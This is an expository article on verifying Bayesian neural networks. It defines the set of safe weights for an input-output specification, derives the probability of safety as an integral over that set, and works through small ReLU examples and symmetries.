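# Probabilistic robustness of Bayesian neural networks: the safe-weight set and the probability of meeting a specification

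## Background: networks with uncertain weights and worst-case inputs

Training a Bayesian neural network produces a probability distribution over its weights rather than one fixed set, and each draw from that distribution gives an ordinary network. Probabilistic robustness, or the probability of safety, is the probability that a network drawn this way gives a permitted output on every input in a chosen set. The idea combines Bayesian inference, which supplies the distribution, with research on verifying fixed networks against worst-case inputs, which supplies the test each drawn network must pass.

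### A network as a function of its weights

A feed-forward network turns an input into an output layer by layer. Write $x$ for the input, a vector of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and $w$ for the weight vector, one long list of all the network's adjustable numbers. Those numbers fill a weight matrix $W^{(k)}$ and a bias vector $b^{(k)}$ for each layer, and the computation runs

$$z^{(0)} = x, \qquad \zeta^{(k+1)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k+1)} = \sigma(\zeta^{(k+1)}).$$

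The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(t) = \max(0, t)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer has no activation, so its $\zeta$ is the network's output, $f_w(x)$. In a classifier, the output holds one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

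With one input and one hidden unit the whole network is

$$f_w(x) = w_2 \max(0,\; w_1 x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad w = (w_1, b_1, w_2, b_2).$$

This is a piecewise linear function of $x$ when the weights are fixed, but it is not piecewise linear in the weights when the input is fixed, because $w_1$ and $w_2$ multiply each other whenever the hidden unit is active.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weight vectors chosen before any data arrive, often a Gaussian centred on zero. The training data $D$ consist of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of inputs and labels. The likelihood $p(D \mid w) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$ measures how probable those labels are if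 the weights are $w$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

Weight vectors that fit the data well gain probability, and the others lose it. To predict the label of a new input, the usual method averages the predictions of all weight vectors, weighted by their posterior probability.

The numerator is easy to evaluate for any single $w$, but the denominator is an integral over every possible weight vector. For a model with no hidden layer, a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the integrand is quadratic in $w$ and the integral has a textbook formula. With even one hidden ReLU unit, that formula no longer applies, because $w_2$ multiplies a maximum that contains $w_1$. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, say exact inference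 fails both because the number of weights is very large and because the functional form of a network does not suit exact integration. Evaluating the integrand on a grid is also impractical for large networks. With ten values per weight, a grid needs $10^4$ evaluations for the four-weight network above and $10^{1000}$ for a network with a thousand weights.

The posterior is also hard to work with because it has many peaks. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves $f_w$ unchanged, so under a standard prior each peak has many identical copies elsewhere in weight space. Practitioners therefore use approximations, and the two standard ones produce very different kinds of output.

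### Variational inference

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual family consists of Gaussians with independent weights (the "mean-field" family): weight $j$ has its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$, and no weight is correlated with any other. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For a candidate $q$,

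$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid D)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big) - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] + \log p(D).$$

The intractable $p(D)$ appears only in the last term, which does not depend on $q$, so an optimiser can ignore it. The remaining terms balance staying near the prior against fitting the data. Bayes by Backprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues, draws standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at each training step, sets $w_j = \mu_j + s_j \epsilon_j$, and adjusts $\mu$ and $s$ with the same gradients that ordinary training uses. Training $\mu$ and $s$ instead of $w$ doubles the number of trainable parameters.

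A later safety analysis receives a formula. The analyst can draw as many fresh weight vectors as needed at almost no cost, and can also compute the exact probability of any weight box, meaning a set in which each weight ranges over its own interval $[l_j, u_j]$. Independence turns that probability into a product of one-dimensional terms,

$$\prod_j \left[ \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j - \mu_j}{s_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j - \mu_j}{s_j}\right) \right],$$

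where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

A single Gaussian can only approximate the posterior, because it has one peak and the posterior has many. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, notes that independent Gaussians tend to underestimate posterior uncertainty and that the fit is highly sensitive to settings such as the initial variance and the weight on the prior term. If the initial variance is too high, training can settle on a network that is uncertain about everything. The spread of a fitted Gaussian therefore depends on these settings as well as on the data. *probly* (2026) describes a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, and its benchmark illustrates current practice. The benchmark fits an independent Gaussian and predicts with 100 weight samples. For the ImageNet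 photographs, the prior mean is the weight vector of an already trained network, and the standard deviations start at 0.001.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior without assuming a shape for it. It builds a Markov chain, a random walk through weight space that in the long run visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The method treats the current weight vector as a particle on a surface whose height is $-\log p(w \mid D)$. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for many small steps using the gradient, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects the simulation's numerical error. The rule uses only ratios of posterior densities, so $p(D)$ cancels.

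In this case the safety analysis receives a finite list of weight vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(N)}$ and no formula for the density between them. It then has to estimate the probability of a weight box by counting how many of the listed vectors fall inside it. An analyst could instead treat the list as the distribution, giving each vector probability $1/N$. The probability of safety is then the fraction of the $N$ networks that are safe, which $N$ separate checks could determine exactly, but it describes only those $N$ networks.

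Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested how well such a list represents the posterior in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using 512 specialised processors to sample the weights of a 20-layer image classifier. They compared independent chains with a diagnostic that equals about 1 when the chains agree. The value was below 1.1 for roughly 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but it was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) tested the same samples on corrupted versions of the photographs and found accuracy differences of up to 8% between chains on some corruptions. Agreement between chains on ordinary test images is therefore weak evidence that they agree on worst-case ones.

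The main objection to sampling has long been that it takes too much computation, but that objection may be weakening. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that drawing samples with current methods, which include more than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, takes about as long as the initial optimisation once each chain has a good starting point. They cite image networks with 11 to 73 million parameters. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its supporting results come from Sommer's own sampler, but these networks are much larger than the toy problems sampling was once limited to.

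From here on, $q(w)$ denotes the weight distribution under analysis, whichever method produced it. Probabilities computed under $q$ may differ from those under the true posterior. For example, a narrow Gaussian around one well-behaved network can give a higher probability of safety than the true posterior would, and no later step of the analysis will detect the discrepancy.

### Worst-case inputs

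The second ingredient comes from a discovery about ordinary networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and the second condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values valid. The exact problem is hard, so they solved it approximately, and for every network and every sample they studied they found a misclassified image that a person could hardly tell from the original. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations"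 and attribute the weakness mainly to how close to linear networks are. In a linear function of thousands of pixels, a tiny change to each pixel, with its sign matched to that pixel's weight, adds up to a large change in the output.

Random testing is a poor way to find adversarial inputs. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and still measured 51% accuracy. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size brought the accuracy of a small network to zero. A network can therefore pass any number of random tests near an image and still fail on an untested input nearby. Anyone worried about an attacker or a rare, serious failure needs a statement about all the inputs in a region.

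### What a verifier establishes for a fixed network

Verification aims at such a statement. The user supplies a specification $(T, S)$, where $T$ is a set of inputs and $S$ a set of permitted outputs. $T$ might contain every image whose pixels each lie within $\epsilon$ of a given photograph, and $S$ every output in which the correct class has the highest score. A network with fixed weights $w$ satisfies the specification if

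$$f_w(x) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in T.$$

A single input in $T$ with an output outside $S$ proves a violation, and an attack algorithm may find one quickly. A failed attack doesn't prove that the specification holds, because $T$ usually contains infinitely many inputs and no finite set of tests can cover them all. Verifiers therefore analyze whole sets of inputs. In bound propagation, the verifier passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer to compute limits that the output cannot exceed. If everything within those limits lies in $S$, the specification holds. If not, the specification may still hold because the limits may be too loose, so many verifiers split the problem into smaller pieces and try again.

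A verifier sometimes runs out of time before it reaches a verdict, so the annual competition for these tools allows three outcomes: holds, violated and unknown. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, reports on the July 2026 competition, which had eleven teams and 13 tools on the results list. A correct verdict earned 10 points, an unknown earned none and a wrong verdict lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with systematic splitting. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round, so whether a counterexample very close to the boundary of $S$ is a violation can depend on the software that runs the network.

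### Random weights and a chosen input

A fixed network either satisfies a specification or does not. In a Bayesian neural network the weights are random, so the verdict is random too. Some draws give a network that satisfies the specification and others give one that does not, and the natural question is how probable the first kind is:

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{w \sim q}\big(f_w(x) \in S \ \text{for every } x \in T\big).$$

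The weights are the only source of randomness in this expression. As Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), the definition puts no distribution on the inputs. It is equivalent to drawing the weights first and then letting an adversary who sees them pick the worst input in $T$ for that network.

A network with a single weight shows the difference. Let $f_w(x) = \max(0, wx)$, let $T$ be the interval $[0.8, 1.2]$, and suppose the specification permits outputs up to 1.2. For positive $w$ the adversary's best choice is always $x = 1.2$, so the network satisfies the specification exactly when $w \le 1$. If $q$ is a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, then $P_{\text{safe}} = \Phi(2) \approx 0.977$. The draw $w = 1.05$ gives a forbidden output only for inputs above about 1.143, so an input picked uniformly from $T$ would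 be harmless about 86% of the time. The draw still counts as a failure because the adversary can choose $x = 1.2$.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, introduced a measure of this kind and estimated it by sampling weights and verifying each resulting network, which gives an estimate with a stated error and confidence level. A year later, Wicker and colleagues instead computed a lower bound that holds with certainty. A verifier built for fixed networks cannot produce such a bound alone, because it handles one weight vector at a time and the bound has to cover a continuous range of them. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, write that having to search weight space for safe weights makes the Bayesian problem significantly harder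 than verifying a fixed network.

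## From a specification to the set of safe weights

Searching for safe weights requires an exact criterion for safety, which the specification $(T, S)$ provides. For a given network architecture, the specification determines a fixed region of weight space that contains exactly the safe weights, and this region doesn't depend on training.

### The input set

For image classifiers, analysts usually start from a test input $x^*$ and let $T$ contain everything within a distance $\epsilon$ of it:

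$$T = \{x : \|x - x^*\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

The norm determines the shape of $T$. Under the maximum norm ($p = \infty$), each coordinate may change by up to $\epsilon$ independently, so $T$ is a box. Under the Euclidean norm ($p = 2$), $T$ is a ball. The squared changes can then sum to at most $\epsilon^2$, so a larger change to one coordinate leaves an attacker less room to change the others.

Boxes suit bound propagation, which handles one interval per coordinate. To verify a round ball, an analyst can enclose it in a box and verify the box instead. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* that a proof for the box also covers the original set $T$, but a failed proof does not establish a violation. The box can be much larger than the ball, because its corners lie $\epsilon\sqrt{m}$ from the centre when the input has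 $m$ coordinates. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 28 times the ball's radius.

The sides of a box can differ in length. The same paper uses widths of 0.016, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.05 in a collision-avoidance problem whose four inputs describe an encounter between two aircraft. $T$ can also consist of several pieces. Two of the rules that Wicker and colleagues checked in 2020 apply to three separate boxes at once. In the theory, $T$ need only be compact, which for sets of this kind means closed and bounded.

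### Permitted outputs as linear constraints

Both of these papers describe $S$ by a list of linear inequalities on the output $y = f_w(x)$:

$$S = \{y : C y + d \ge 0\}.$$

Each row of the matrix $C$, with the matching entry of the vector $d$, gives one inequality, and a permitted output satisfies all of them. Batten and colleagues work with a single row.

Suppose the rule is that class $c$ keeps the highest score. Write $e_j$ for the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The rule requires $y_c - y_j \ge 0$ for every rival class $j$, so $C$ has one row $(e_c - e_j)^\top$ per rival and $d$ is zero. With three classes and $c = 1$,

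$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For ten digit classes, $C$ has nine rows. We can check the signs with an output that should pass. The scores $(5, 2, 1)$ give $Cy = (3, 4)$, and both entries are positive, as required.

The test is useful because the published matrices differ. Batten and colleagues give the correct class the coefficient 1 and the rival $-1$, which agrees with the rows above. The 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues describes the opposite signs, $-1$ for the true class and 1 for the target class, with the inequality $Cy + d \ge 0$. If those entries share a row, the inequality allows exactly the outputs in which the target class scores at least as high as the true one. The text puts the entries on the diagonal, however, so they are in separate rows and would not compare the two scores. This looks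 like a slip in the description, since the paper's results on correctly classified images would make little sense under either reading.

The 2020 paper has the right signs but includes an extra row. Its matrix for the digits is square, and the row for the predicted class $i$ contains a single 1, which requires $y_i$ itself to be positive. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can violate this requirement, so the extra row excludes some networks that classify every input in $T$ correctly. A lower bound on the probability of safety computed with this row still holds for the intended rule, although it may be lower than necessary, but an upper bound computed with it might not hold.

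The sign $\ge$ also accepts ties. A network whose weights are all zero gives every class the score 0, so it satisfies "class $c$ keeps the highest score" for every $c$. An analyst who wants to exclude ties can set every entry of $d$ to $-\kappa$, with $\kappa > 0$, which requires class $c$ to lead by at least $\kappa$.

For regression with one output, the usual rule is that the prediction stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of a target $y^*$. Two inequalities express it, $y - y^* + \delta \ge 0$ and $-y + y^* + \delta \ge 0$, so

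$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} \delta - y^* \\ \delta + y^* \end{pmatrix}.$$

Wicker and colleagues (2020) train a network on noisy data around the curve $y = x^3$ and take $T = [-0.2, 0.2]$ and $S = [-5, 5]$, so $y^* = 0$ and $d = (5, 5)$. The curve stays within 0.008 of zero on $T$, so almost all of the tolerance is left for the network's uncertainty.

Some rules for aircraft do not fit the linear format. The 2020 paper also studies a vertical collision-avoidance network with nine outputs, each the reward for one possible advisory to the pilot. The network selects the advisory with the highest reward. One advisory, labeled $D$ in the formulas, is to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more.

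"Always advise $D$ in this region" works like the class rule, with eight rows $(e_D - e_j)^\top$. "Never advise $D$ in this region" is harder, because flipping the signs of those rows would demand that every other advisory beat $D$, in other words that descent come last. The rule only asks that at least one advisory score as high:

$$S = \{y : \max_{j \ne D} y_j \ge y_D\}.$$

No matrix can encode the rule exactly, because any set of the form $Cy + d \ge 0$ is convex and the set of outputs that satisfy the rule is not. A convex set contains the midpoint of any two of its members. With three advisories and descent listed first, the outputs $(1, 1.5, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1.5)$ both satisfy the rule, but their midpoint $(1, 0.75, 0.75)$ advises descent. The 2020 paper states the rule in words and does not give a matrix.

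An analyst can recover a linear constraint by choosing one advisory that descent must not outscore. The row $(e_{\mathrm{COC}} - e_D)^\top$, with $d = 0$, requires "clear of conflict" to score at least as high as descent throughout the region. If several of the nine advisories order a descent, each gets its own row. The resulting constraint is stricter than the original rule. Proving it is enough to establish that rule, but a network that correctly advises a climb fails the constraint if "clear of conflict" scores below descent at some input in the region.

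$S$ can also limit confidence. To certify that a network stays uncertain about images unlike its training data, Wicker and colleagues (2023) allow only softmax outputs in which no class has a probability above a threshold such as 0.4. The constraint $0.4 - p_i \ge 0$ is linear in the probabilities $p_i$ but not in the scores, so here the softmax must be treated as part of the network.

### The safe-weight set

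Given a specification, the safe-weight set collects every weight vector whose network satisfies it:

$$H = \{w : f_w(x) \in S \ \text{for every } x \in T\}.$$

$H$ depends on the architecture, $T$ and $S$, but not on the weight distribution $q$. Retraining the network on new data therefore changes $q$ but not $H$, as long as the specification stays the same.

The set is therefore just as meaningful for ordinary networks. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025) look for the largest connected region of parameter space in which they can certify that every point meets a specification. They then project later updates onto that region, so the updated model still meets the specification whatever data or algorithm produced the update. Any region certified this way is a subset of $H$.

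Two other ways of writing $H$ make it easier to work with. One treats the inputs separately. If $H_x = \{w : f_w(x) \in S\}$ is the set of weights that behave acceptably on the single input $x$, then

$$H = \bigcap_{x \in T} H_x.$$

Each further input can only remove weights, so testing finitely many inputs can overstate safety but never understate it.

The other way uses the worst-case margin, the smallest slack in any constraint at any input:

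$$m(w) = \min_{x \in T}\, \min_i\, \big[C f_w(x) + d\big]_i, \qquad H = \{w : m(w) \ge 0\}.$$

For the class rule, $m(w)$ is the smallest lead that class $c$ has over any rival anywhere in $T$. For "never advise descent", the inner minimum becomes a maximum over the alternatives,

$$m(w) = \min_{x \in T}\, \max_{j \ne D}\, \big(f_{w,j}(x) - f_{w,D}(x)\big),$$

and the order of the two operations matters, because "clear of conflict" may beat descent at one input and a climb may beat it at another. Only the sign of $m(w)$ decides membership. Multiplying a row of $C$ and its entry of $d$ by ten changes the margin but not $H$. Finding that sign for a single $w$ is the verification problem for a fixed network, which is already hard.

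The definition also settles what happens when the specification changes. If $T$ grows, more inputs have to pass, so $H$ shrinks or stays the same. If $S$ grows, more outputs are acceptable, so $H$ grows or stays the same:

$$T \subseteq T' \ \Rightarrow\ H(T', S) \subseteq H(T, S), \qquad S \subseteq S' \ \Rightarrow\ H(T, S) \subseteq H(T, S').$$

In the regression example, increasing $\epsilon$ makes the specification stricter, while increasing $\delta$ makes it looser. Wicker and colleagues get the effect of $\delta$ backwards when they discuss that experiment, saying that increasing either quantity tightens the specification and therefore lowers the bounds.

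A specification can also be split into parts. The safe-weight set for a union $T_1 \cup T_2$ is the intersection of the sets for $T_1$ and $T_2$. The 2020 paper uses this for rules that cover three boxes. It analyses each box and combines the results with the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failure. If a random network fails on each box with probability at most 0.01, it passes on all three with probability at least 0.97. The same reasoning applies to the rows of $C$, so an analyst can treat the rule for ten digits as nine single-row specifications.

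### Why H has a probability

A probability distribution over weights assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is defined only if $H$ is measurable. $H$ is the intersection of one set of weights for each input in $T$. A countable intersection of measurable sets is always measurable, but $T$ usually contains uncountably many inputs, so $H$ might not be. If the set for each input is closed, $H$ is measurable, because any intersection of closed sets is closed and every closed set is measurable.

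It is therefore enough to show that each $H_x$ is closed. Fix $x$, and suppose that the weight vectors $w^{(1)}, w^{(2)}, \dots$ lie in $H_x$ and converge to $w$. A network combines sums, products and activation functions, so if the activation function is continuous, as ReLU is, then $f_w(x)$ is continuous in $w$. The outputs $f_{w^{(n)}}(x)$ therefore converge to $f_w(x)$. These outputs lie in $S$, and $S$ is closed, so $f_w(x)$ also lies in $S$. Hence $w \in H_x$, so $H_x$ is closed.

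This argument does not require $T$ to be compact. Compactness ensures that $T$ contains a worst-case input, since a continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum, and that $m(w)$ varies continuously with $w$. For a strict specification, in which ties count as failures, the safe-weight set is $\{w : m(w) > 0\}$. This set is open because $m$ is continuous, so it is also measurable.

### A network with two weights

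A small network, adapted from an example by Batten and colleagues, makes $H$ visible as a region of the plane:

$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)\big), \qquad T = [-1, 1], \qquad S = \{y : y \le 1\}.$$

In the linear format, $C = -1$ and $d = 1$. The outer ReLU does not change $H$ here, because it only turns negative outputs into zero and the specification has no lower limit.

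The inner unit computes $\max(0, w_1 x)$. Over $T$ its largest value is $|w_1|$, at $x = 1$ if $w_1$ is positive and at $x = -1$ if $w_1$ is negative. If $w_2 \le 0$, the output is zero everywhere. If $w_2 > 0$, the largest output is $|w_1| w_2$. The margin is therefore $m(w) = 1 - \max(0, |w_1| w_2)$, and

$$H = \{(w_1, w_2) : w_2 \le 0 \ \text{ or } \ |w_1|\, w_2 \le 1\}.$$

The region consists of the lower half of the plane and everything in the upper half on or below the two curves $w_2 = 1/|w_1|$. If the weights are independent standard Gaussians, the region has probability about 0.90.

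Batten and colleagues use the single input $T = \{1\}$. Enlarging $T$ to the whole interval removes weights from the safe set, as the third row of this table shows.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Output at $x = 1$ | Largest output on $[-1, 1]$ | In $H$ for $T = [-1, 1]$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,\ 0.5)$ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| $(0.5,\ 2)$ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| $(-2,\ 1)$ | 0 | 2 | no |
| $(1.25,\ 1.25)$ | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | no |
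| $(3,\ -4)$ | 0 | 0 | yes |

The table also shows that $H$ is not convex. The points $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ are safe, but their midpoint $(1.25, 1.25)$ is not. Both safe points give the same function, $\max(0, x)$, so averaging two weight vectors that give the same safe function can produce an unsafe network. For the same reason, checking the network at the mean of $q$ gives little information about the networks around it.

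How ties are treated can matter a lot in this example. If the limit is 0 instead of 1, the condition $y \le 0$ holds on the whole half-plane $w_2 \le 0$, which has probability one half under the same Gaussians. The strict condition $y < 0$ holds nowhere, because the outer ReLU never gives a negative output.

### Why the boundary consists of polynomial pieces

The curves $w_1 w_2 = 1$ and $-w_1 w_2 = 1$ are solutions of polynomial equations, and similar equations arise for every ReLU network. For a fixed input and a fixed set of active hidden units, the output is a polynomial in the weights, with degree up to $K + 1$ for a network with $K$ hidden layers. This is because each active unit passes its value on unaltered and each inactive unit passes on zero. Every path from an input to an output through active units therefore contributes a term proportional to the product of the weights along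 it, and the bias terms contribute similar products. A unit switches on or off where its incoming value is zero, which is also a polynomial equation in the weights.

With a whole box of inputs, the worst input depends on the weights. For fixed weights, $T$ divides into polyhedral pieces on which the network is linear in $x$, so the margin on each piece reaches its minimum at a corner. Each corner solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients are polynomials in the weights, so its coordinates and the margin there are ratios of polynomials. Setting the margin to zero and multiplying out the denominator gives a polynomial equation. There are finitely many activation patterns and corners, so the boundary of $H$ consists of finitely many polynomial pieces.

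Mixed-integer linear programming, a standard exact method for verifying ReLU networks with fixed weights, requires expressions that are linear in the unknowns. Batten and colleagues point out that it cannot be applied directly when the weights are also unknown, because multiplying weights from successive layers produces polynomial terms.

If a hidden unit is inactive, small changes to the weights feeding it leave the output unchanged, and Batten and colleagues use this to decide in which directions to enlarge a weight box. A large enough change, however, will switch the unit on. Staying in $H$ is also guaranteed only if the unit remains inactive for every input in $T$, not just the central one. In the two-weight network, the output is zero whenever $w_2 < 0$, so both weights can change without affecting it as long as $w_2$ stays negative.

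### Copies and unbounded directions

Many different weight vectors compute the same function, and all of them lie on the same side of the boundary. For a network with one hidden layer,

$$f_w(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, \sigma(u_j^\top x + b_j) + b_0,$$

where $u_j$ holds the weights entering hidden unit $j$ and $a_j$ the weights leaving it. Swapping hidden units leaves this function unchanged, so a safe weight vector with $n$ distinct hidden units has $n!$ safe versions, counting itself. The regression network in the 2020 paper has 128 hidden units, which gives about $4 \times 10^{215}$.

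These copies do not make a network any safer, and a Gaussian concentrated around one of them gives the others almost no probability. They do affect the shape of $H$, which Wicker and colleagues describe as in general not connected. The two-weight region is connected, because shrinking both weights towards zero never raises the output, so every safe point has a safe path to the origin. The safe set can be disconnected for a slightly larger network. An example is the network with two hidden units and no biases, $f_w(x) = a_1 \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 x) + a_2 \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 x)$, when the output must be at least 1 at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. Each unit responds only to the input whose sign matches its $u$, so a safe network needs either $u_1 > 0 > u_2$ or $u_2 > 0 > u_1$. Any path between these two cases takes $u_1$ through zero, where the first unit outputs nothing and the second can respond to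 only one of the inputs. $H$ therefore has two separate parts, and swapping the units turns one into the other.

ReLU networks have a continuous symmetry as well. Since $\sigma(\alpha t) = \alpha\, \sigma(t)$ for every $\alpha > 0$, multiplying everything that enters a hidden unit by $\alpha$ and dividing everything that leaves it by $\alpha$ cancels out:

$$(u_j,\ b_j,\ a_j) \ \mapsto\ (\alpha u_j,\ \alpha b_j,\ \alpha^{-1} a_j).$$

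*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states this rule for one hidden layer. In a deeper network, each hidden unit $v$ has its own factor $\lambda_v$. The weight from unit $v'$ to unit $v$ is multiplied by $\lambda_v / \lambda_{v'}$ and the bias of $v$ by $\lambda_v$, while the factors for the network's inputs and outputs stay at 1 (*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, 2024). Permuting hidden units within a layer, along with their weights and biases, leaves the network's function unchanged for any activation function that acts on each coordinate separately (*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, 2024). A tanh network therefore has the permutation symmetry but not the rescaling symmetry, because $\tanh(\alpha t)$ is not $\alpha \tanh(t)$.

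The rescaling factors have no upper limit. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) studies the set of parameters reachable from one network by positive rescalings of its hidden units, and that set is unbounded whenever some unit has a nonzero incoming weight or bias. If a unit's incoming weights and bias are all zero, the unit outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output. In both cases, a ReLU network with at least one hidden unit has an unbounded $H$ unless $H$ is empty. In the two-weight example, rescaling moves a point along a curve $w_1 w_2 = \text{constant}$, and the strip of safe weights gets thinner as $w_1$ grows. At $w_1 = 100$, the largest safe value of $w_2$ is 0.01.

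Rescaling does not change whether the weights are in $H$, but it changes their distance to the boundary. The weights $(0.707, 0.707)$ and $(5, 0.1)$ compute practically the same function, $0.5 \max(0, x)$. A square of safe weights can extend about 0.29 in each direction around the first, but only about 0.10 around the second. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that any quantity that changes when the weights are rescaled without changing the function is a property of the chosen weights, not of the learned function. The density $q(w)$ and the size of the largest safe box around $w$ are two such quantities.

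Some deeper networks have symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling, which *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) studies. These symmetries add more safe copies but don't change the definition of $H$.

### What a specification leaves out

Membership in $H$ implies nothing about inputs outside $T$. For the digits, the 2020 paper uses $\epsilon = 0.025$ for networks with one hidden layer and $\epsilon = 0.001$ for those with two. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel changes the pixels at the edge of a stroke by far more than either value, so the shifted image lies outside $T$ even though a reader would hardly notice the shift.

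When a network has few inputs, an analyst can cover the whole input space. In their 2023 collision-avoidance study, Wicker and colleagues divide it into 1.8 million boxes, with a separate specification for each. This is impossible for images, because even splitting the range of each of 784 pixels in half produces $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$.

The choice of $S$ can hide errors too. In the 2020 digit experiments, the protected class is the one the Bayesian network predicts for the test image. If that prediction is wrong, a high probability of safety means the network is reliably wrong throughout $T$. The 2023 collision-avoidance specifications use the true label instead, which avoids this problem but requires knowing the label.

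A specification is also all-or-nothing. With a limit of 1, outputs of 1.01 and 100 count as equal failures, even if only the second would do damage. Some rules concern more than one input at a time, such as a rule that raising a certain feature must never lower the score. To express such a rule as a pair $(T, S)$, an analyst can run two copies of the network with the same weights and treat the two inputs as one longer input. The 2023 paper lists monotonicity and individual fairness among the properties its format can capture, although its experiments cover only adversarial robustness.

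Being in $H$ also doesn't make a network useful. In the two-weight example, half of the plane consists of networks that output zero for every input. A collision-avoidance network that always outputs "clear of conflict" satisfies "never advise descent" in every region, including one where another aircraft is approaching and the pilot should climb.

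## The probability of safety as an integral over the safe weights

The probability of safety, $P_{\text{safe}}$, is the total probability that the weight distribution $q$ assigns to the safe-weight set $H$, which contains the weight vectors that are safe under the specification.

### The derivation

Draw a weight vector $w$ from $q$ and ask whether its network satisfies $(T, S)$. By the definition of $H$, the answer is yes exactly when $w$ lies in $H$, so "the drawn network satisfies the specification" and "$w \in H$" describe the same event. Let $\mathbf{1}_H(w)$ equal 1 if $w$ is in $H$ and 0 otherwise. Then

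$$\begin{aligned}
P_{\text{safe}} &= \Pr_{w \sim q}\big(f_w(x) \in S \ \text{for every } x \in T\big) \\
&= \Pr_{w \sim q}(w \in H) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\mathbf{1}_H(w)\big] \\
&= \int \mathbf{1}_H(w)\, q(w)\, dw = \int_H q(w)\, dw.
\end{aligned}$$

The third line holds because the average of a zero-one variable is the probability that it equals 1. The last line is that average as an integral, without the part of weight space where the integrand is zero. Wicker and colleagues gave this identity in 2020, and Batten and colleagues stated it for any probability density $q$, Gaussian or not.

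The integral is linear in $q$. If an analyst fits two Gaussians from different starting points and mixes them equally, the combined probability of safety is the average of their separate probabilities, so 0.99 and 0.60 give 0.795. Wicker and colleagues (2023) add the complementary form, $P_{\text{safe}} = 1 - \int_K q(w)\, dw$, where $K$ is the set of unsafe weights. This form is often easier to calculate.

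The integral runs over weights only. The inputs enter through the indicator,

$$\mathbf{1}_H(w) = \min_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f_w(x) \in S\big],$$

which a single bad input sets to zero, however rare that input may be. Some statistical methods for ordinary networks work the other way round: they fix the weights, put a distribution on the inputs and estimate how often the output is wrong. Cardelli and colleagues object that adversarial examples often fill a negligible part of the input space, so such a frequency can be close to zero even when they exist.

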